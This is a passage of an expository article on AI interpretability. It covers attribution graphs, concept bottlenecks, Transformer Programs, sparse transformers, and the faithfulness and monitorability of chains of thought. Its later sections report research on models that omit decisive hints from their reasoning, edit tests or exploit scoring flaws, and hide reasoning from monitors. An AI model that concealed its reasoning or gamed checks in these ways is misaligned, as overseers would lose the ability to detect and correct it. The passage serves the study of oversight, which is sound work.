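Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the case of a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Its graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The pregnancy and blood pressure features activated the preeclampsia features most strongly, and these in turn activated features for further symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model had also represented.

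The researchers could therefore use the graph to answer something like MYCIN's WHY. The explanation was less satisfactory for a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, partly through features for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but each of the man's listed symptoms contributed at most weakly to those features. The researchers could see the diagnosis in the activations but not a clear reason for it, whereas MYCIN would have listed the conditions of the rule it was evaluating.

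Reading a graph also takes skill. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often see the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, but needs more time for experiments to check that picture.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

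Attention is the largest omission from attribution graphs, which show the information a head moves but not why the head attended where it did. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This prediction comes from an induction head, which attends to a word that came after an earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model then predicted it. In the programs recovered from small transformers, the `select` line provides the missing information.

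The omission matters even more when choosing a position means choosing the answer. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature on option B, but not how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

The transcoder also fails on some prompts. The researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitalization and scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the refusal back to the request.

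A graph normally leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the model's output. For example, some features make the model decline to answer by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may therefore require searching tens of millions of inactive features for one that should have been active.

The features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders reduce the error terms, but their features are even more specific, which makes it harder to recognize the same step in two prompts. The researchers group such features by hand, so some of the simplicity of a published graph comes from their grouping.

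Cross-layer transcoders can also show a simpler mechanism than the one the model uses. For a prompt about capital cities, a graph built with a separate transcoder at each layer showed "Copenhagen" features activating one another in a chain of seven steps. The cross-layer version moved all these features to the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but less faithful if the original model goes through those steps.

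### Adding attention to the graphs

Other groups can now test the method, because Anthropic released its software in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Several groups have since built their own versions. According to Neuronpedia, a website that displays features and graphs, the tools work with open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. It splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that is reading and one at the position being read. The translation into RASP splits the score into pairs of variables in much the same way. In the Aunt Sally example, one pair would be a feature for "the current word is Aunt" and, at "Sally", a feature for "the previous word is Aunt".

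This fills the main gap but makes the graphs more complicated. With about 235 active features at each position, one attention head comparing two positions involves about 55,000 pairs of features, and the behavior may depend on many heads together. Anthropic's team has since shifted from decomposing whole models to work with nearer-term uses in safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

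## Can networks be trained so that their steps are readable?

Researchers can constrain a network during training so that what it learns is easier to read. Some make it predict named concepts before the answer, some allow it only operations that translate into code, and some remove most of its connections. Decompiling and circuit tracing, by contrast, start from a network trained only to give good answers.

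### Predicting named concepts first

A radiologist grading arthritis in a knee x-ray looks for findings such as bone spurs and a narrow space between the bones. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade x-rays from the same findings. The first part of the network, *g*, turns the x-ray *x* into values for ten such concepts. The second part, *f*, predicts the grade using only those ten values, so the network computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, the researchers gave one layer exactly one neuron per concept and trained those neurons to match radiologists' labels. They built similar networks to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing color.

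They trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, *f* learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, *f* learns from the predictions of an already trained *g*. In *joint* training, *f* and *g* learn together by minimizing the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
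| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised the error rate by two to seven percentage points. All of these models also need training examples that someone has labeled with concepts.

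Because *f* receives only the concepts, a person can correct one of them and get a new answer. If the network reports a bone spur that a radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but that test was optimistic because the researchers assumed that all birds of a species have the same attributes and that people never misjudge them.

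Corrections can also fail. When the researchers set λ to 0.01 for the knee model, training put little weight on matching the concept labels, and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the model's grades slightly worse. The neuron labeled "bone spur" evidently encoded something other than whether a bone spur was present.

### Leakage

Researchers call this problem *leakage*. The concept values contain information about the answer that the concepts themselves do not. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a network that must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, but has only two concepts, which can be taken as "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". Yes-or-no values would settle the answer for 4s and 5s but leave the network guessing about the other eight digits, so it could be right 60% of the time if all digits are equally common.

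Concept values are usually probabilities, however. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so *g* might give a 9 a 3% probability of being a 4, but give a 0 only a 0.01% probability. The second part of the network can learn to use such differences to classify digits that neither concept describes. A person who sees a 3% probability of a 4 wouldn't know that it means the digit is probably odd.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

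I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

where *y* is the answer, *c* the yes-or-no concepts, *ĉ* the probabilities, and H the remaining uncertainty. In the digit example, the first term is 0.8 bits, because the yes-or-no concepts leave an even choice for eight digits in ten. If the probabilities revealed whether every digit was odd or even, the second term would be zero and the leakage would be 0.8 bits.

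*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage occurred even with random concepts unrelated to the task, and that it increased with the number of concepts. The paper examined three remedies, including training the concept part before choosing a task, but none prevented leakage completely.

A simple test for leakage is to retrain the network after randomly reassigning the concept labels to other images. The labels then contain no information about the image or the answer, so a network that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its proposed model showed no sign of leakage, but that an earlier model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final part could predict the class from continuous concept values.

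Rounding the values to yes or no stops this leakage but can make the model less accurate. A list of concepts seldom contains everything relevant to the answer, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck may discard the rest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that restricting some models to the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce their accuracy. This may partly explain why the independently trained bird model had an error rate about four percentage points higher than the joint model's. Under independent training, *f* never sees predicted values, so it cannot learn to exploit them.

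Even without leakage, a concept bottleneck shows only one intermediate stage. Nobody can read how the network got from pixels to "bone spur". In the knee model, *f* is a small neural network, so a radiologist can test it by changing its inputs but cannot read its rule. People entered findings like these into MYCIN, which then displayed a chain of rules leading from them to a diagnosis.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

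The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It fills in masked words in blocks, whereas most language models always predict the next token. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of text. In blind ratings, people judged that the automatic concept names fitted the evidence slightly better than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 on a five-point scale).

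Steerling's concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the weights that score the possible tokens. It divides the final state **h** of the residual stream into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, **u** is a weighted sum of directions for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and **ε** is the remainder. A token's score is **h**·**W**, where **W** is that token's weights, so it splits into **k**·**W** + **u**·**W** + **ε**·**W**. For example, if a medical concept has an activation of 0.8 and the dot product of its direction with the weights for "dose" is 2, the concept adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score for "dose".

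Madsen and colleagues stress that this division is exact, which follows from defining **ε** as whatever the concepts fail to capture. The sum would be exact even if the concepts meant nothing, just as error terms make an attribution graph match its model. The researchers therefore had to make the network use its concepts. They sometimes removed **ε** during training, and to limit leakage they sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labeled ones. Their measure of how much of a prediction goes through concepts rose with scale, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together, so the score can be high even when predictions depend mostly on unnamed ones.

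Users can suppress or strengthen a concept without retraining the model, but the edits can have side effects. When the researchers subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", the scores for unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept favored.

The concept layer appears to have only modest drawbacks. It contains 4% of the model's weights. In tests on smaller models, across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but that gap could come from the concepts, from less training, or from both.

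The drawback may be small because most of the model is unconstrained. Everything below the concept layer is still a transformer with ordinary, unlabeled activations. If such a model completed the sentence about Dallas, the layer could show which concepts raised the score for "Austin", but not whether the model had first inferred that Dallas is in Texas. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead places concept values at several layers of a transformer. This could reveal intermediate steps, but the network learns these concepts itself, so people still have to interpret them.

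### Networks that convert directly to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrained every operation in a transformer. Instead of adding to shared numbers in the residual stream, each component of a *Transformer Program* writes its result to a separate place, as a named variable that later components leave unchanged. The other constraints determine what a component can do:

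- An attention head reads particular variables and learns a matching rule, such as "at position 5, look for position 4". It copies a value from the single closest match.
- A second type of head counts the matches instead.
- A group of neurons acts as a lookup table. If it reads two variables with eight possible values each, the table has 64 entries.

Gradual training cannot directly adjust a choice such as which variable to read, because there is nothing halfway between two variables. The researchers therefore trained probabilities for every choice and gradually concentrated them until each head in effect used one option. After training, they kept the most probable options and converted each head and table into Python. The code gives the same outputs as the final network, and a person can run it line by line in a debugger.

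In the simplest example, the network had to continue sequences such as "a1b2b2a" with the number that followed the last letter's earlier occurrence, here 1. A network with two layers of one head each learned this perfectly. Its code implements an induction head, which also copied lists in the decompiled transformers.

Other programs were less elegant. One that sorted short sequences with over 99% accuracy had about 300 lines and relied on many rules of thumb. Part of one head's matching rule was:

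```
if position in {1, 2}:
    return token == "1"
if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
    return token == "4"
```

The head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling the later ones. If the number is present, it becomes a more likely answer at that position. Each line is clear, but a programmer would be unlikely to sort a list this way.

Friedman and colleagues reported more than 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs on these tasks and two others and checked whether whole answers were correct. Depending on the task, inputs had at most seven symbols, at most 15 brackets, or two numbers of up to two digits.

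| Task | Individual outputs correct | Whole answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count symbols that are equally common | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |
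| Add two numbers, with letters marking the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% |

Larger models and better-chosen training examples raised the last two figures to 76.30% and 84.22%, which is still poor for sums this small. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the original tasks, and led by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. A Transformer Program slightly outperformed a small standard transformer on one language task, finding names in news sentences.

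Training seems to be the main difficulty. For many tasks, people can write correct programs within the constraints, but training fails to find one. In one addition run, the network answered 90.50% of problems correctly while its choices were still mixtures of options, but the program extracted then answered 14.16% correctly.

Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find and repair a fault. A counting program that made no errors on its test set output "six" when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label "7" to output, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the network five times. All five versions gave the correct answer for all 335,922 possible inputs.

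Frequency ranking was harder to explain. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a program should have listed 4, 3, 1, but it listed 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counted four 4s, but the final weights used that count to lower the score of 3 by 8.6 points and the score of 4 by only 1.4, so 4 beat 3 for second place. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake but not the whole method, because the program had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Transformer Programs have an exact trace, as MYCIN did, but a person may still be unable to follow the reasoning through the whole program, even on these tiny tasks.

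A successor, the Discrete Transformer, also handles tasks whose intermediate values are continuous. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performs about as well as MIPS, the system that extracts Python from recurrent networks, on the discrete tasks both can do.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. They mainly constrained the number of connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually removed most of them over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept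 over many neurons. They also applied a milder constraint that kept only about one in four activations nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They compared sparse models with *dense* models, which are ordinary models with nearly all weights nonzero. When the two kinds of model predicted code equally well, the circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

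One circuit closes a quotation. Python accepts single or double quotes, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron is positive for either kind of quote. A second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value produces a double quote and a negative value a single one.

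The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This explanation predicts two mistakes, and the researchers found both in the full model. A very long nested list dilutes the average, so the model closes it with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model closes a simple list with too many. Long lists could also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the circuit's small size alone.

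A third circuit comes closest to readable multi-step reasoning. To work out whether a variable named `current` holds text or a set, the model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigned its value. Later it uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and circuits for harder tasks still contain neurons that do several jobs.

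*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much is readable, using an automated procedure that looks for a simple description of each weight. Among the nonzero weights that mattered most to the model's predictions, the procedure found a description for up to 20 to 30% in sparse models and at most 3% in dense ones.

### Small circuits can be misleading

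A circuit that performs a task on its own may not show how the full network does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the work with short stories instead of code. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she".

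Some neurons also changed meaning when the search removed the rest of the network. One neuron detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model put 81% of its probability on the right pronoun then.

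This replication set the removed parts to zero instead of to their average activation, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. It also tested the search for circuits, not the sparse training, so sparse training could still be useful with a stricter search. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damaged the full model's performance on the circuit's task, but they acknowledged that their circuits did not meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. One proposal in the comments on the replication is to remove random or deliberately unfavorable combinations of parts, so that a circuit cannot rely on errors canceling out.

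### The price of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Their zero weights save little time because AI chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the hardware that does this provides about 16 times the computing speed of the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the work, calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" and describes the need to train new models as a drawback accepted to get clean circuits.

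Scale is limited too. Among sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones predicted better and had smaller circuits. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but set only 25 to 90% of the weights to zero, so even the sparsest model had about 42 million nonzero weights.

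Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, small mappings that translate activations between the models before every attention and neuron layer. The training pushed the sparse model to compute the same thing as the dense one at each point, so that either model could take over from the other partway through a run.

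Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing a value in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. When they changed the value for the type of quote from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a value for whether a line of code should end in a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers picked the values by hand. The dense model evidently used information that the bridge could translate, but it might have processed that information differently from the sparse model. For larger models, the researchers suggest training sparse counterparts only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception or refusing requests.

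## Does written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in tens of thousands of words. This *chain of thought* looks like what MYCIN's designers wanted. It is in ordinary English and can deal with any subject, and a reader can disagree with a single step.

MYCIN's trace recorded the rules the program had run, whereas a chain of thought is part of the model's output. The model produces each word of it the same way it produces the answer, with a full pass through its layers, and the text need not mention what happened there. For example, the model that added 36 and 59 along parallel paths described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 when it explained its answer.

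That model wrote its explanation after the answer, though, whereas a chain of thought comes first. A model takes in everything it has written so far when it chooses the next word, so a written step can help cause the answer, and models need written steps to solve some problems.

### When a model needs to write things down

In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upward through the layers. An attention head in layer 60 can read earlier positions, but only the inputs to layer 60 at those positions. A result computed in layer 60 can therefore reach layer 10, at that position or any later one, only if the network writes it as text, which enters at the first layer on the next pass.

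Suppose a puzzle lists who reports to whom in a large company and asks who is 50 steps above a certain clerk. If a network has 96 layers and needs four of them to look up one boss, it can follow at most 24 steps in one pass. It can still solve the puzzle by writing down the name it reaches after 24 steps and the name it reaches after 48. If someone changed the second name, the answer would change.

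The limit is less sharp in practice because networks can find shortcuts. For example, if every position looks up its boss's boss at the same time, each further round doubles the distance covered. But any network of this kind can take only a limited number of consecutive steps without writing. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results, which a person may not be able to understand.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

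A chain of thought is faithful if its steps contributed to the answer and it leaves out nothing important that also contributed. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

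Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a programming model writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the program, but gives a false reason. A reader can still tell that it cheated. Conversely, a complete log of a transformer's activations is perfectly faithful, but nobody could catch a cheating model by reading it.

Monitorability also depends on who is reading the reasoning and what they want to check. A chain of thought may contain every step of a calculation but not mention that the model had already seen the answer in a file. Such a record would be enough to check the arithmetic, but it would mislead someone looking for cheating.

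### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

The standard test of faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Both changes biased the models toward the indicated answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers that followed the bias, only one mentioned it.

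The explanations were often plausible. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the soccer player Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" made sense. Without the bias, it correctly wrote that "the eighteen" meant the 18-yard box. When the examples favored the option "implausible", it wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or referred to golf.

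Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two that had such training. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored option A or an answer embedded in the question's metadata. When the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint than when they mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

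Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made models mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

These results show that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive cause of the answer. They are weaker evidence about long reasoning, because a model can use a hint like "the professor favors A" in a single pass, without writing about it. In 2025, the evaluation group METR tested models with hints too complicated to use without working them out. The written reasoning then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint, as the argument about layers predicts.

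### Changing the steps, and separating them

Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning matters by altering it, much as an interchange intervention alters an activation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The results varied by task. The model's answers with and without a chain of thought differed less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

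On the first kind of question, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasons. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their strictest method, *factored decomposition*, has three stages:

1. The model breaks the question into subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, where it cannot see the original question.
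3. It receives the subquestions with their answers and uses them to answer the original question.

For the question about the state containing Dallas, one context would contain only "Which state is Dallas in?" and another only "What is the capital of Texas?" A model that sees only the second question cannot adjust its answer to fit a conclusion it has already reached about the first, or a user's suggestion about the final answer.

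The researchers compared factored decomposition with ordinary chains of thought by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and adding the biases that Turpin and colleagues had used. Factored decomposition made the final answer depend more on the written steps and less on the biases, but its answers were somewhat less accurate, perhaps because some questions do not divide cleanly into parts that make sense alone.

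The method brings back some of MYCIN's structure. A subquestion is like one of MYCIN's goals, and its answer can help answer any question that depends on it. But nobody can read how the model answers each subquestion, although splitting a question more finely makes these unreadable steps smaller. A bias can also still affect which subquestions the model generates.

### An opportunity that developers could lose

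In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing AI companies, universities and institutes argued that chains of thought were worth protecting. They said that reading a chain of thought can reveal an intention to misbehave because models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough, and tend to write it out even when they do not have to. They conceded that some misbehavior will go unnoticed, but said that this is true of every other known method of oversight.

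Both reasons could stop applying. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers whether or not the text leading to them is legible. If developers penalize reasoning that looks bad, the reasoning may look better while the behavior stays the same. New designs might let networks do long reasoning in their activations, without text. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when making training decisions.

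The first large measurements were encouraging. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. They also reported that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor, although it takes more compute to run.

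### Less reasoning on the page

OpenAI reported a substantial drop less than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using the tests that Guan and colleagues designed. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about it, and the researchers already know the right answer. There are three kinds of test:

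- *Intervention:* researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether it influenced the answer.
- *Process:* the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps taken.
- *Outcome:* the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the way its work is scored.

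The score is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed at greater lengths, but not everywhere. In a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, as in the work of Turpin and colleagues three years earlier. However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, and in this kind of case the answer had become a better guide to the influence than the reasoning.

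Nobody had asked Astra to hide anything in those tests. OpenAI also found that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contained when researchers instructed it to. Astra scored 60.9% on this, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast, a trade news site. Unlike in earlier models, the ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalized the chain of thought directly. So avoiding direct rewards and penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning readable.

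Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning. Anthropic says that its successor, Mythos 5.2, solves more problems without writing out its reasoning.

The most direct evidence comes from tests that allow no written reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes such tests by AISI, in which Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier solved problems that would take at most about six minutes.

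*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on a research forum, used a wider set of 37 benchmarks. The models had to answer immediately, and Astra produced no hidden reasoning. The table gives some of the results.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind colored grids) | 1% | 55% |
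| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic puzzle on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

The first task resembles the puzzle about bosses, and Astra made no errors with chains of up to ten lookups. But it failed most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which people usually solve by a long series of deductions.

The post estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is very uncertain because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks. The real data alone gave 2.5 hours. To get a more plausible curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and arrived at 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what evidence supported that assumption, the researchers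 answered that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably fail at least some very long tasks.

Another result shows computation that the text does not describe. When the researchers added 500 numbers, counting upward, to each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, although counting contributes nothing to the mathematics. The extra positions give a network more places to work in parallel, but not more consecutive layers. Meaningless filler did not help when Lanham and colleagues tried it on a 2023 model.

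Forkast also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that sends activations through the same layers several times. If so, Astra can take more consecutive steps before it has to write anything, which raises the limit in the puzzle about bosses. However, OpenAI is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

### How much monitoring still works

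AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from the institute's pre-release tests of models that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used expert interviews to describe how this might happen in *Loss of Oversight*. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the changes were coming faster than they had expected.

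Reading chains of thought is still useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that hidden misbehavior may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI similarly considers monitoring most useful when misbehavior is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. When told to leave something out of their reasoning, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, but they had trouble continuing to omit it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

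A limit on the length of unwritten reasoning is a weaker safeguard if the limit keeps rising. Reasoning equivalent to six minutes of a student's work allows little planning, but the equivalent of 40 minutes is enough to compare several courses of action. One reader of the time-horizon estimate pointed out that a model on a long task could also repeat reasoning of this length any number of times. Another replied that competent monitoring should still catch ambitious plans, because they take longer than an hour.

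The signatories of the 2025 paper now have to deal with the problem in their own products. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of them and has warned against a race into unmonitorability. It adds that under the EU's code of practice for AI, the reports on monitorability that the paper requested are filed with the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card does not state the limit. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations directly.

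### Translating activations into words

If a model no longer writes down an intermediate result, the result may still be in its activations. Nobody can write translations for activations by hand, as MYCIN's programmers did for its functions, so researchers train another model to translate them.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on a varied set of tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how one works:

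1. Researchers run the *subject model*, the one they want to understand, on a text. They save its residual stream at one layer, which gives one list of numbers per token.
2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "What is this model trying to do?", and include one placeholder for each of those tokens.
3. They insert the saved activations at the placeholders while the oracle processes the question.
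4. The oracle writes its answer one token at a time.

In symbols, the oracle assigns a probability to each possible answer *y*,

*P*(*y* | *q*, *H*)

where *q* is the question and *H* is the saved activations. The oracle begins as a copy of the subject model, which presumably helps because the copy already uses activations of the same form. Further training then adjusts a small set of added weights.

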